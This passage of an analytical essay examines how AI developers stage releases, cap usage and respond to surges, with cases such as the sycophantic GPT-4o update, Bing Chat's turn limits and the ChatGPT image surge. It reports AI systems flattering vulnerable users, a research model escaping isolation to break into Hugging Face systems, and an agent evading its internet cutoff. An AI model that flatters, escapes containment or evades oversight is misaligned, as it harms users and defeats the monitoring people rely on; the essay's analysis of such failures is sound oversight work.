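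On 30 March 2011 the FTC announced charges and a proposed settlement. It alleged that Google had used Gmail data for its social network, Buzz, without the consent its privacy policy promised. Some people who declined Buzz by clicking "Nah, go to my inbox" got some of its features anyway, and the option to turn Buzz off didn't fully remove them. Google settled without admitting that it had broken the law. It had to set up a comprehensive privacy program, the first required by an FTC settlement, and pay for independent audits every two years for 20 years. After a public comment period, the FTC voted 4–0 to make the settlement final. Google closed Buzz in December 2011.

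The terms the FTC announced dealt with consent, honesty and privacy management, but didn't require Google to test its next product on outsiders before releasing it.

### How a surge breaks the stages

Google skipped the middle stages with Buzz, but a surge can also disrupt a carefully planned staged release. Scarcity makes invitations more attractive, as OpenAI found when it launched its video app Sora 2 by invitation in 2025. If a trial starts with 1,000 people, every new user can invite four others, and all the invitations are used, the fifth round alone adds 1,024,000 users. At two days a round, that takes ten days. To keep the stage small, a developer has to limit the total number of places as well as the invitations per person.

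The invited group also changes as it grows. The developer may have chosen the first thousand users for variety, but the next million join because they saw what someone else did with the feature and want to do the same. Some may buy an invitation or borrow an account, so the developer no longer knows who it is studying.

A surge generates a lot of evidence. A million people using a feature for one day make a million user-days, and the harm that had a 26% chance of appearing in a three-day trial of 10,000 people would occur about ten times. But the developer gets all this evidence in one day, with no pause to read the complaints and decide whether to continue. It also learns nothing about harms that take longer to appear, because no one has used the feature for more than a day.

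Limiting the number of users doesn't limit the number of people who see what they make. If 10,000 testers each post one picture a day, and 200 people see each picture, the trial reaches up to two million people daily. A deceptive or abusive picture can harm viewers even if they can't use the tool themselves. Viewers also create demand for the tool, as the Ghibli craze suggests.

Rivals can also make a stage pointless. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2, two young computer scientists from Brown University published their own model of the same size. Anyone OpenAI was trying to keep away from such a model could now download one. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 three months later. Commercial rivals can also discourage a slow launch. Google was entering a market in which Facebook had recently passed 400 million users, and it is hard to start slowly with a network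 that people join because their friends are there. This may help explain why Google wanted millions of users on the first day, although Jackson and Horowitz didn't give it as a reason for skipping outside testers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A staged release can fail without a surge in adoption. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, ChatGPT already had about 500 million weekly users. There was no rush to the new version, and most people didn't know it existed. OpenAI replaced the old version with the new one for a mass audience in two days.

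The problem began in training, where OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

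The update also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

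The combined model did well in automated tests, and the small share of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch review had no test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes an instruction not to flatter. OpenAI had research projects on emotional reliance and mirroring but hadn't yet made them part of the review. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand worried about its tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the trial users' approval and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

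The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday the 25th. OpenAI then spent two days monitoring early use and feedback. Users soon began posting alarming replies from ChatGPT. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), one person claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. The brief also cites serious cases of delusion from a New York Times investigation, but doesn't link them to the April version.

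By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and this quickly removed much of the flattery. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects, so the quick fix may partly have corrected a second mistake. On Monday the 28th OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Users had the flattering model for three to five days.

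A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Users noticed the flattery within a weekend, so it wasn't a rare failure that 10,000 people might miss in three days, and the trial group had almost certainly met it too. But OpenAI was measuring approval, which flattery increases, so testing more users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. A longer trial might have helped if people had grown tired of the flattery. Georgetown Law quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

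Pausing the rollout partway might have limited the damage. If OpenAI had stopped at 5% of its audience for the weekend, the update would have reached about 25 million weekly users instead of 500 million, and their complaints would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. But the flattery was exposed partly because people compared screenshots in public, and if most of their friends had still had the old version, they might have taken a few odd replies for isolated mistakes.

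### What OpenAI promised

In its account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to:

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block the launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good
- add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases, for users who want to give feedback before launch
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
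- improve its automated tests, including new ones for sycophancy, and its A/B tests
- check more thoroughly whether its models follow the Model Spec
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

The first promise directly addresses the April decision, since it would let testers' doubts outweigh good scores. But OpenAI didn't specify how strong those doubts must be, so it could keep the promise and still launch a similar model. The alpha phase could help if OpenAI asks volunteers what bothers them. If it only counts how many approve, it could miss the problem, because volunteers may like flattery as much as the users in the A/B test did.

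Outsiders soon asked whether the changes would work. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, sjadler (2025), who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, agreed that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy but asked what such tests would have shown. In July 2025 Georgetown Law concluded that nobody outside the company could tell whether it had made the promised changes. OpenAI had published summaries of its fixes but no technical details, and had not arranged an independent check of them.

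Some later evidence is encouraging, though indirect. The 2026 pause in staff access to the long-running model shows that OpenAI can act on what it sees in actual use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists monitoring after release and lessons from other deployed models as sources for its risk assessments. But OpenAI says in the framework that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess harmful manipulation. That category mainly covers things like influence operations, so it wouldn't necessarily include a chatbot that flatters its users. None of this shows whether a few testers' doubts would now lead OpenAI to hold back a model that users like.

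### Reviews between stages in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI described three stages for its most advanced models: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or decide against release. It tightened its requirements after a research model escaped from isolation in July 2026 and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

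| Stage | Who uses the model, and how | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | The model's own training to behave as intended, classifiers, monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations use it widely | The same training, classifiers, investigation after the fact |

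OpenAI treats giving a model to staff as a large increase in risk. At that stage, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Before staff get the model, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around safety restrictions and whether its behaviour is easy to monitor. OpenAI also replays records of earlier work with its coding tool, Codex, to see how the new model tends to act. The staff version has the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have.

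Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, uses automated attacks to test its safeguards, and reviews monitoring alerts from staff use. Outside organisations test the most capable models. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for dangerous users across many accounts, which can reveal patterns that a single conversation would not show. OpenAI also limits some abilities to approved specialists, through its Daybreak program for cyber defence and its Rosalind program for the life sciences. A developer can keep a feature at this stage indefinitely instead of opening it to everyone.

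Close monitoring can catch a problem quickly when the developer knows what to look for. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in a training exercise found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI stopped the work about two and a half hours after that. With GPT-4o, by contrast, OpenAI watched the new version for two days before it was sure something was wrong, because it had no alarm for flattery.

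A review between stages protects people only if the reviewers sometimes say no. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and a board committee chaired by Zico Kolter oversees these decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site about OpenAI's nonprofit, reported Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. At other times it had asked for more data before a final review. The two requests for delay are better evidence than a written policy, but the quoted testimony doesn't cover what was wrong with the models or what changed during the delays.

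These reviews are designed for new frontier models, so a new feature built on a model OpenAI has already released might not get a full review. They also treat nearly all outside users as a single stage. OpenAI decides separately how quickly to extend a feature from the first outside user to the last, and in April 2025 it allowed two days.

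## Capping use and rationing computing power

A developer can still limit how much people use a feature after opening it to everyone. Developers set usage caps to keep servers running, to reduce harm, or to control costs and sell subscriptions, and a cap's purpose should determine when it ends. More chips are a good reason to lift a cap that protects servers, but not a cap that limits harm. A cap that raises revenue may be permanent, and users can usually pay to get around it. In autumn 2026, for example, Musk said xAI had restricted its Grok Bot because of cost, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’*.

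A per-user cap limits how many images or messages each account gets a day, and a per-conversation cap ends a chat after a set number of exchanges. Many developers give free users lower caps than subscribers. A developer can also close registration without affecting existing users.

Similar caps can have different purposes. In November 2026, free users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek got notices that they could no longer continue long conversations after a week's break. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) attributes the limits to a shortage of chips. In 2023, Microsoft restricted long conversations because its chatbot misbehaved in them.

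### What a cap does to harm

Suppose a feature has a million users. One per cent of them make 50 images a day and the rest make 2, for a total of 2.48 million images. If the developer caps everyone at 3 a day, the heavy users' output drops by 94%, from 500,000 images to 30,000. The cap doesn't affect the other users. The total drops by 19%, to 2.01 million.

The cap's effect on harm depends on how much of the harm heavy users cause. If they cause a share *s* of it, and each person's harm is proportional to the number of images they make, the cap reduces total harm by a fraction 0.94 × *s*.

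| Where the harm comes from | Heavy users' share of harm | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Every image is equally risky | 20% | 19% |
| Heavy users' images are ten times as risky | 72% | 67% |
| Only heavy users cause harm | 100% | 94% |
| Only light users cause harm | 0% | 0% |

In every row, the failure rate per image is the same after the cap as before it. The cap only reduces the number of images, and growth in users can undo that. With the cap in place, users make 2.01 images each on average, so 23% more users would bring the total back to 2.48 million, which could take a day during a surge. A developer that wants to limit the total number of images has to limit the number of accounts too.

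A per-user cap also slows down people who keep trying to get a forbidden image. Suppose each attempt independently has a 3% chance of getting past the safeguards. Someone who can try 50 times in a day has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 9% for someone who can try 3 times. But after 30 days at 3 attempts a day, the chance is 94%. The cap therefore gives the developer a few weeks to notice the pattern and ban the account. This works only if refused attempts count towards the limit and the person doesn't open more accounts.

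### The ChatGPT image surge, March 2025

When OpenAI launched its GPT-4o image generator on 25 March 2025, free users were due to get it the same day, with a usage limit from the start. Robison reports in *OpenAI rolls out image generation powered by GPT-4o to ChatGPT* that a spokesperson said the limit was the same as for DALL-E, the company's earlier image generator, but had no number to share.

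On 26 March, Altman wrote that the images were "wayyyy more popular than we expected" and that free users would have to wait "for a while", according to Engadget's *OpenAI delays rollout of ChatGPT's image generator to free users*. Orosz writes that OpenAI began gradually rolling out the feature to free users on 27 March, despite the heavy load.

Altman announced the temporary rate limits on the same day, but Nolan notes that he didn't say what they were. Altman also promised free users three images a day, which TechRadar's *‘Our GPUs are melting’* described as a restriction, although it was the first allowance for those who were still waiting.

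OpenAI also made free users wait longer for their images. The original system had to finish an image once it had started, so engineers couldn't move work from busy hours to quiet ones. During the surge, they built a system that queued free users' requests when load was high and made the images when chips became available. Changing an existing image took as much computing as making a new one, so users who kept adjusting a picture added heavily to the load.

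Morris (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT* that rising demand led Altman to ask users to "please chill on generating images" and forced OpenAI to withdraw some of the access it had just given. The reported million sign-ups in one hour came on 31 March, when new users were also having trouble registering (Engadget, *ChatGPT gained one million new users in an hour today*, 2025). Morris found the site working normally on 1 April.

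OpenAI's engineers told Orosz that they had avoided major outages, but BGR's *Why Did ChatGPT Go Down This Week?* reported downtime, which Altman acknowledged. Both accounts may be right, if the engineers didn't count short or partial failures as major. The lasting fix combined the new queue, more efficient code and extra computing power. OpenAI went back to its normal rate limits shortly after the peak.

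Altman publicly attributed the delay and the rate limits to demand and overloaded chips. The safety section of OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), covers blocked requests, hidden labels that identify an image as AI-made, and a tool for tracing images back to the model. OpenAI's safety addendum also describes refusals by the chat model and extra protections for minors. Neither document lists a usage cap as a safeguard, so OpenAI wasn't presenting the delay or the rate limits as safety measures.

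The planned cap of three images a day was too loose to reduce harm much, even by accident. In the generator's first week, 130 million people made 700 million images, or about five each. At three a day, they could have made 2.7 billion, almost four times as many. The comparison is rough because many people joined partway through the week and subscribers had different limits, but it suggests that the cap would have affected only people who made far more images than average.

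The delay for free users probably did more, since it kept most of ChatGPT's audience away from the generator for two days. OpenAI could have used that time to look for problems in subscribers' images. The engineers' account of those days is about keeping the service running.

### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and gradually admitted people from a waiting list. It did not limit the length of conversations.

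A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could repeat itself, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft thought that a long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. The company expected most users never to see the problem, because it took a lot of prompting.

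On Friday 17 February, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the chatbot no longer used the earlier messages. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* said that the vast majority of people found their answer within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

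A cap on turns per conversation can lower the failure rate, which a daily limit on images can't do. Suppose the chatbot fails once in 100,000 turns during the first 15 turns of a conversation, and once in 1,000 after that. One conversation of 50 turns would produce 0.035 failures on average. Ten conversations of 5 turns would produce 0.0005, which is 70 times fewer for the same number of turns.

Microsoft gave the same reason for the limit of 50 turns a day, but the limit of 5 turns per conversation already prevented long conversations. The daily limit may have had another purpose, such as saving computing power.

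Users soon asked for longer chats. Within days Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day, and said it wanted to bring back long conversations responsibly. It later made further increases, reported in Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* and *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10*, and in Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

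| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | no limit | no limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| a few days later | 6 | 60 |
| about a week after the first cap | 6 to 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft was in effect releasing longer conversations in stages, with a chance to stop at each increase. It started at a third of the length at which it had seen trouble. By June the limit was twice the length at which the trouble had appeared. Either the model had become better at long conversations or Microsoft had become more willing to accept failures. In March a Microsoft vice president, Yusuf Mehdi, cited "steady progress with quality of experience", but Neowin noted that he gave no specifics.

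Unlike OpenAI's limits in 2025, this cap had an explicit safety purpose. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on responsible AI, lists the turn limit among the company's measures against harm, along with the waiting list and a sign-in requirement. Because of the waiting list, fewer people encountered the problem before Microsoft found it. Microsoft said in *The new Bing and Edge* that its internal testing would not typically have found such long and intricate chats.

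Bing is stronger evidence that caps work in general than that they work during a surge, because Microsoft was controlling how many people could join. But turn limits don't depend on the number of users, so each conversation would still have ended after 5 turns if ten times as many people had joined.

### Nano Banana, August to November 2025

Google added an image editor called Nano Banana to its Gemini app in late August 2025. Many people used it to turn photos of themselves or their pets into pictures of toy figurines. In two weeks, Gemini gained 23 million users, and new and existing users together edited 500 million images, according to *Here’s why usage of Gemini’s Nano Banana image editor is growing*. On 11 September, Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the app, wrote that India had discovered the editor. He later called the demand "a full-on stampede" and said that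 Google would have to set temporary limits.

Those limits didn't stop the growth. Google (2025) put the total at well over 500 million images on 12 September, and *4 tips for using Nano Banana to create amazing images* (Marini, 2025) put it at more than 5 billion by 2 October.

The Nano Banana surge is known mainly for its size rather than for harm, and a strict cap doesn't explain why. During the craze, Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reported a free allowance of up to 100 images a day. A cap of 100 wouldn't prevent any images in the million-user example, where even the heavy users make only 50. If the editor did cause little harm, that was mostly because of other safeguards or because figurines are harmless.

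It's also hard to tell how much harm there was, because Google's totals count images without separating out those that broke its rules. Singh (2025) reported in *India leads the way on Google’s Nano Banana* that privacy and safety concerns were emerging by mid-September in India, the country that used the editor most.

Google capped free use of the next version, Nano Banana Pro, much more tightly than the original editor. In November 2025 it cut the allowance from three images a day to two, probably because of high demand, Android Authority reported. As with the original editor, capacity was probably short.

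### Closed registration in 2026

Two companies responded to shortages of computing power in 2026 by refusing new subscribers. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions to its Kimi K3 model in July because demand exceeded its computing power, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan after releasing its Astra model. It had increased its computing power 9.5-fold since 2023 but still needed time to add more, according to *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

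Closing registration could be a strong safety measure. It stops new users from cancelling out the effect of a per-user cap, and it keeps out the people whose behaviour the developer knows least about. Existing users can keep using the feature, so the developer can continue to learn from them.

Moonshot's and OpenAI's pauses weren't designed to limit harm. OpenAI closed one expensive plan to new subscribers, which does little to keep out someone who can do the same harm with a cheaper one. To limit harm, a developer would need to close the risky feature to new accounts on every plan. It would also need a different test for reopening, because these two companies could reopen once they had enough chips, whether or not they had learned anything about how new subscribers behave.

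### Do safety checks compete with users for chips?

The calculations so far assume that safeguards work as well during a surge as before it. That might not be true if the safety checks need the same chips as the user requests waiting to be processed.

The checks take substantial work. Orosz reports that the 2025 generator checked the request and the finished picture, and also ran checks throughout generation that could stop an image partway.

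There is some evidence that different services at OpenAI competed for resources during the 2025 surge. ChatGPT still shared a few groups of computers and a database with other OpenAI products, and engineers hurried to separate them. File storage, databases and the sign-up system also came under strain. But these examples don't show that image requests ever took computing power away from safety checks. To settle that, OpenAI would need to publish the share of images it checked during the surge, how long each check took, and whether it changed the threshold for blocking.

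The more computing power the checks use, the more tempting it would be to skip them. Suppose a company's chips can make 60,000 images an hour without checks, and checking an image takes a tenth as much computing power as making it. With checks, the company can make about 54,500 an hour. Dropping them would raise output by 10%, which is little help if demand is five times what the company can supply. But if checking an image takes as much computing power as making it, dropping the checks would double output, and an overloaded company might find that hard to resist.

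Safety checks can save computing power by blocking requests before the chips generate an image. If such a check uses 2% as much computing power as generating an image and blocks 3% of requests, removing it would increase the load. A check on the finished image doesn't save computing power, because the chips have already generated it. A company that needed to reduce its load would therefore gain most by dropping the last check before the user sees the image.

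Outsiders can't tell how much protection would be lost if OpenAI blocked only prompts or only finished images, because its addendum for the 2025 image generator reports one combined score for both. On prompts from outside red teamers, the two together kept 95.5% of cases within policy without the chat model's own refusals.

The developer can decide before launch what happens when a check is late. If the system hides the picture until the check is complete, a shortage of chips makes users wait, but if it shows the picture after a fixed time, a shortage lets unchecked pictures through. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Images 2.5 as running the check before the user sees anything, which fits the first design. A queue like the one OpenAI built in 2025 makes this design easier to keep because it spreads both image generation and the checks over quieter hours.

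A developer should also account for the computing power that checks use when it sets a cap. In the example where a check uses a tenth as much computing power as an image, the company should promise users no more than 54,500 images an hour. If it promises 60,000, it will have to break the promise or skip checks.

### Do caps favour people who pay?

Most of these caps restricted free users more than subscribers. During the image surge, OpenAI's engineers worked to keep the generator available to subscribers while free users' requests were queued. In November 2025 the company limited free users of its video app Sora to six videos a day, left subscribers' limits unchanged and let everyone buy more, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chaos*. Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, blamed overloaded GPUs, but Notebookcheck noted that he didn't say the limit would ever be lifted. A company that introduces a cap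 because of a shortage can easily keep it to sell more videos.

The burden also falls unevenly between countries. Delays for free users of ChatGPT's image generator probably affected many people in India, where it was very popular. A subscription priced in dollars may cost them a much larger share of their income than it costs an American.

Giving free users lower limits than subscribers is defensible when the purpose is to protect servers. Computing power costs money, subscribers have paid for some of it, and six videos a day is still more than free users would get if the service crashed. Peebles said that OpenAI wanted to give access to as many people as possible. Paying doesn't always guarantee a place, as people who wanted the $200 ChatGPT plan found in September 2026.

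This defence doesn't work for a cap that is meant to reduce harm, because paying for an abusive image doesn't make it less abusive. In the million-user example, if subscribers are exempt and all the heavy users subscribe, the cap of three images a day would prevent no images. If half of them subscribe, it would cut the total by 9.5% instead of 19%.

Exempting subscribers would make sense if they caused much less harm per image. They might, since bans work better on people who have given payment details. But a developer should compare violations per image between subscribers and other users before relying on this assumption. xAI in effect relied on it when it kept Grok's image-making on X open to subscribers. Microsoft avoided the question in 2023 by applying its turn limit to everyone in the Bing preview.

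A developer can set one limit to ration computing power and another to reduce misuse. The limit on total images could depend on the plan, with subscribers getting 100 a day and free users 3. The limit on risky uses, such as editing photographs of real people, could be the same for everyone, so that paying for more images would not give subscribers more chances to misuse someone's photograph.

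## Finding problems in the first days and shipping quick fixes

A cap can slow a surge, but the developer still has to find and fix the problems. The first warning usually comes from user reports, automated classifiers, staff reading sampled outputs, or people outside the company.

### Where warnings come from

User reports are easy to collect and can reveal harms that nobody predicted. But people report only what bothers them, and someone who wanted an abusive picture won't complain about getting one. The number of reports also rises with use, so the developer needs to track reports per thousand uses as well as the total.

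A modest decline in quality is hard to spot in user reports. In spring 2026, three separate changes made Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, worse. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and neither staff use nor automated tests reproduced the problems. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

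Classifiers can check every output within seconds, but they work best on harms that resemble their training examples. They also raise false alarms. Suppose users make 10 million images a day and 1,000 of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 900 harmful images and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in twelve would be correct, so people would still have to review the flagged images before the company banned anyone.

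In sampled review, staff read a random selection of outputs, including ones that no user reported and no classifier flagged. This is the best way to estimate how often the feature goes wrong, but it tends to miss rare failures. If staff read 2,000 outputs a day, they will see a fault that affects one output in 100,000 about once every 50 days.

Outsiders sometimes check things the company doesn't. In July 2026, users noticed that running xAI's coding tool in a folder could upload everything in it to the company's servers. One user reported that it had uploaded their passwords, documents and photographs (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). xAI disabled the feature. A classifier that looks for harmful text would have missed this problem. But outsiders can study only things like Grok's public replies and software on their own computers, not other people's private chats.

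### When reports arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose a team can review 6,000 reports a day and normally receives 5,000. A surge then brings 50,000 a day for five days. The backlog grows by 44,000 a day and reaches 220,000. When volume returns to normal, the team can clear only 1,000 backlogged reports a day, so it needs 220 days to catch up.

In general, if *a* reports arrive each day during a surge of *d* days, *b* arrive on a normal day, and the team can review *c*, the time needed to clear the backlog is

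(*a* − *c*)*d* / (*c* − *b*).

Most of the delay occurs because the spare capacity, *c* − *b*, is small. A few extra reviewers therefore help a great deal after the surge but hardly at all during it.

| Response | Backlog after five days | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 220,000 | 220 |
| 1,000 more reviews a day, starting after the surge | 220,000 | 110 |
| Double the team, starting after the surge | 220,000 | 31 |
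| Double the team from the first day | 190,000 | 27 |
| Group duplicate reports, leaving 10,000 a day to review | 20,000 | 20 |

In this example, grouping duplicate reports helps more than doubling the team, because thousands of people may report the same picture and the team needs to judge it only once.

The order of review matters even more. If the team reads reports in the order they arrive, the last report of the surge waits 37 days. Suppose 2% of reports concern something severe, such as a threat to someone's life. That is 1,000 a day during the surge. If the team read these first, it could review all of them on the day they arrive and still have time for 5,000 others.

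The developer needs triage rules, which determine which reports reviewers handle first. The surge is a bad time to write them, because someone would have to read a good sample of reports, agree on categories, change the reporting form and brief the reviewers while the backlog grew by more than 1,800 reports an hour. The developer should therefore decide before launch which reports are urgent, how to group duplicates, and whether to hide reported material until somebody has looked at it.

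Rules written in advance are based on the harms their authors expected, so the team can also read a few hundred random reports a day from the slow queue to look for others. If 1% of the reports in that queue describe a severe harm that the rules don't cover, a sample of 300 will contain about three.

Somebody also has to notice if the reviewing stops. In August, DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported such a halt at xAI's machine-written encyclopedia in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. An alarm set to go off when the oldest unreviewed item passes a certain age would alert the company within days.

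### The Christchurch video, March 2019

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings on Facebook Live. The number of copies of the video then surged, putting the same strain on detection and review as a surge in users of a new feature.

Facebook counted fewer than 200 views during the live broadcast of the New Zealand terrorist attack, and none of the viewers reported it. The first report came 29 minutes after the video began and 12 minutes after it ended, according to *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, by Rosen, a Facebook vice president. Facebook's classifiers also missed the video. Rosen explained that the classifiers needed thousands of training examples, and footage like this was rare. A classifier that flagged anything similar might also have flagged thousands of video game broadcasts, making real emergencies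 harder to find. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, but by then it had about 4,000 views.

Facebook had a triage rule that put reports about live videos at the front of the queue. In 2018 it extended the rule to recently live videos, but only if users reported them for suicide. People reported the Christchurch video for other reasons, so it went through the ordinary procedures. Facebook later said it was re-examining which categories should get faster review.

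Removing the copies was a much larger job. Facebook hashed the original video, creating a digital fingerprint that lets software recognise visually similar videos. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million of them at upload and taking down the other 300,000 or so after people had posted them. To do this by hand, each of Facebook's roughly 15,000 content reviewers would have had to make about 100 decisions on top of their usual work.

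Many copies got past the matching because people had filmed a screen, re-cut the footage or deliberately altered it. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. As a quick fix, it turned on an experimental system that recognised the soundtrack even when the picture had changed. It also banned all copies of the video, including excerpts in news reports and posts that condemned the attack. The ban made decisions simpler for reviewers and software, but it also removed some legitimate reporting.

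Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*, gave the same totals on Facebook's behalf. By those totals, Facebook stopped 80% of the copies it found before anyone saw them. Neither statement gives the number of people who watched the other 300,000. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that copies were still on Facebook a year later.

Some people proposed delaying live broadcasts, as television stations do. Rosen objected that a delay would not help with millions of broadcasts a day, and that it would also slow down user reports. Facebook chose instead to limit who could broadcast. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, announced this plan in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper two weeks after the attack (Taylor, 2019, *Facebook to clamp down on hate in response to Christchurch mosque attack*).

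### Instagram's mistaken suspension, October 2026

Automated systems can also mistake a burst of legitimate activity for an attack. Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time on 17 October 2026, while the coalition was holding events across the United States. Legum (2026) reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that the account was offline for about 90 minutes and that the group couldn't post until after 5 p.m.

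That evening Andy Stone, a spokesperson for Instagram's owner, Meta, apologised and said that frequent posting, sharing or commenting had triggered an automated system. The coalition replied that it had posted only a few times in the previous 24 hours. The next day Stone gave a different explanation, quoted in *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). He said a tool using Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags through the account in intense bursts, at about four times the usual rate, and Meta's security system had taken it for a bot.

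*Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that an automated review identified the mistake about an hour after the suspension, but the coalition said it didn't regain full access until 5:33 p.m. Restoring full access therefore took three times as long as identifying the mistake. A developer that tests how quickly it can block an account should also test the speed of full restoration.

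A fourfold rise in activity is weak evidence of abuse on the busiest day of an organisation's year, or during a product surge, when many ordinary users suddenly do far more than they did the week before. The system could have slowed the tool's requests until somebody checked, which would have protected Instagram's servers without silencing the account.

Legum describes the suspension as one of a series of errors that affected Trump's critics, and reports that Meta didn't answer when asked whether the administration had contacted it about No Kings. The public evidence doesn't establish political interference, but Meta gave people more reason to suspect it by changing its explanation.

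Meta was also replacing human reviewers with language models at the time. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that the models handled about half of review requests by June. Meta told the Financial Times that the models made 13% fewer errors than people. The No Kings case is weak evidence against that figure, since Meta attributed the suspension to a network security system.

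Wallace also describes a safeguard that Meta reported to Brazil's electoral court that month: a person would review any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours. The rule is sensible for accounts that matter most on a particular day, but two hours would have been too slow for No Kings. Its page was back after 90 minutes, and the worst of the damage had already been done by then.

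### Choosing a quick fix

Once a developer knows what is wrong, it can often change something within hours. The times in this table are rough and apply only if the developer has already built the tools it needs.

| Fix | Speed | Reach | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed system prompt | Minutes to hours | Every conversation that uses the prompt | Alters answers on unrelated subjects |
| Word or topic filter | Minutes to hours | Requests or outputs that match | Blocks harmless uses, and users can rephrase |
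| New classifier | Days to weeks | Everything the developer runs through it | Misses unfamiliar cases, or blocks too much |
| Rollback | Hours to a day | All users | Removes improvements and earlier fixes too |

A developer can change a system prompt quickly because it doesn't have to retrain the model, Lucas Hansen of the AI nonprofit CivAI told Fortune. But the change may not reach everyone. For example, Anthropic's published prompts for its website and mobile apps don't apply to its API, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). A developer that fixes one prompt therefore has to check whether the fault remains at other access points.

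A word filter is more predictable than a classifier because engineers can see exactly which words it blocks, but it can't distinguish a request for a weapon from a question about one in a museum exhibit. A classifier can use context, but it needs examples of the new problem, and there may be only a few dozen in the first hours.

When an update causes a problem, the safest choice is often to roll it back, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update in April 2025, because the developer already knows how the old version behaves. A new feature has no earlier version to return to, so the developer may have to switch it off.

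### What over-blocking costs

If users make 100 million harmless requests a day, even a filter that wrongly blocks only 0.1% of them will block 100,000 a day.

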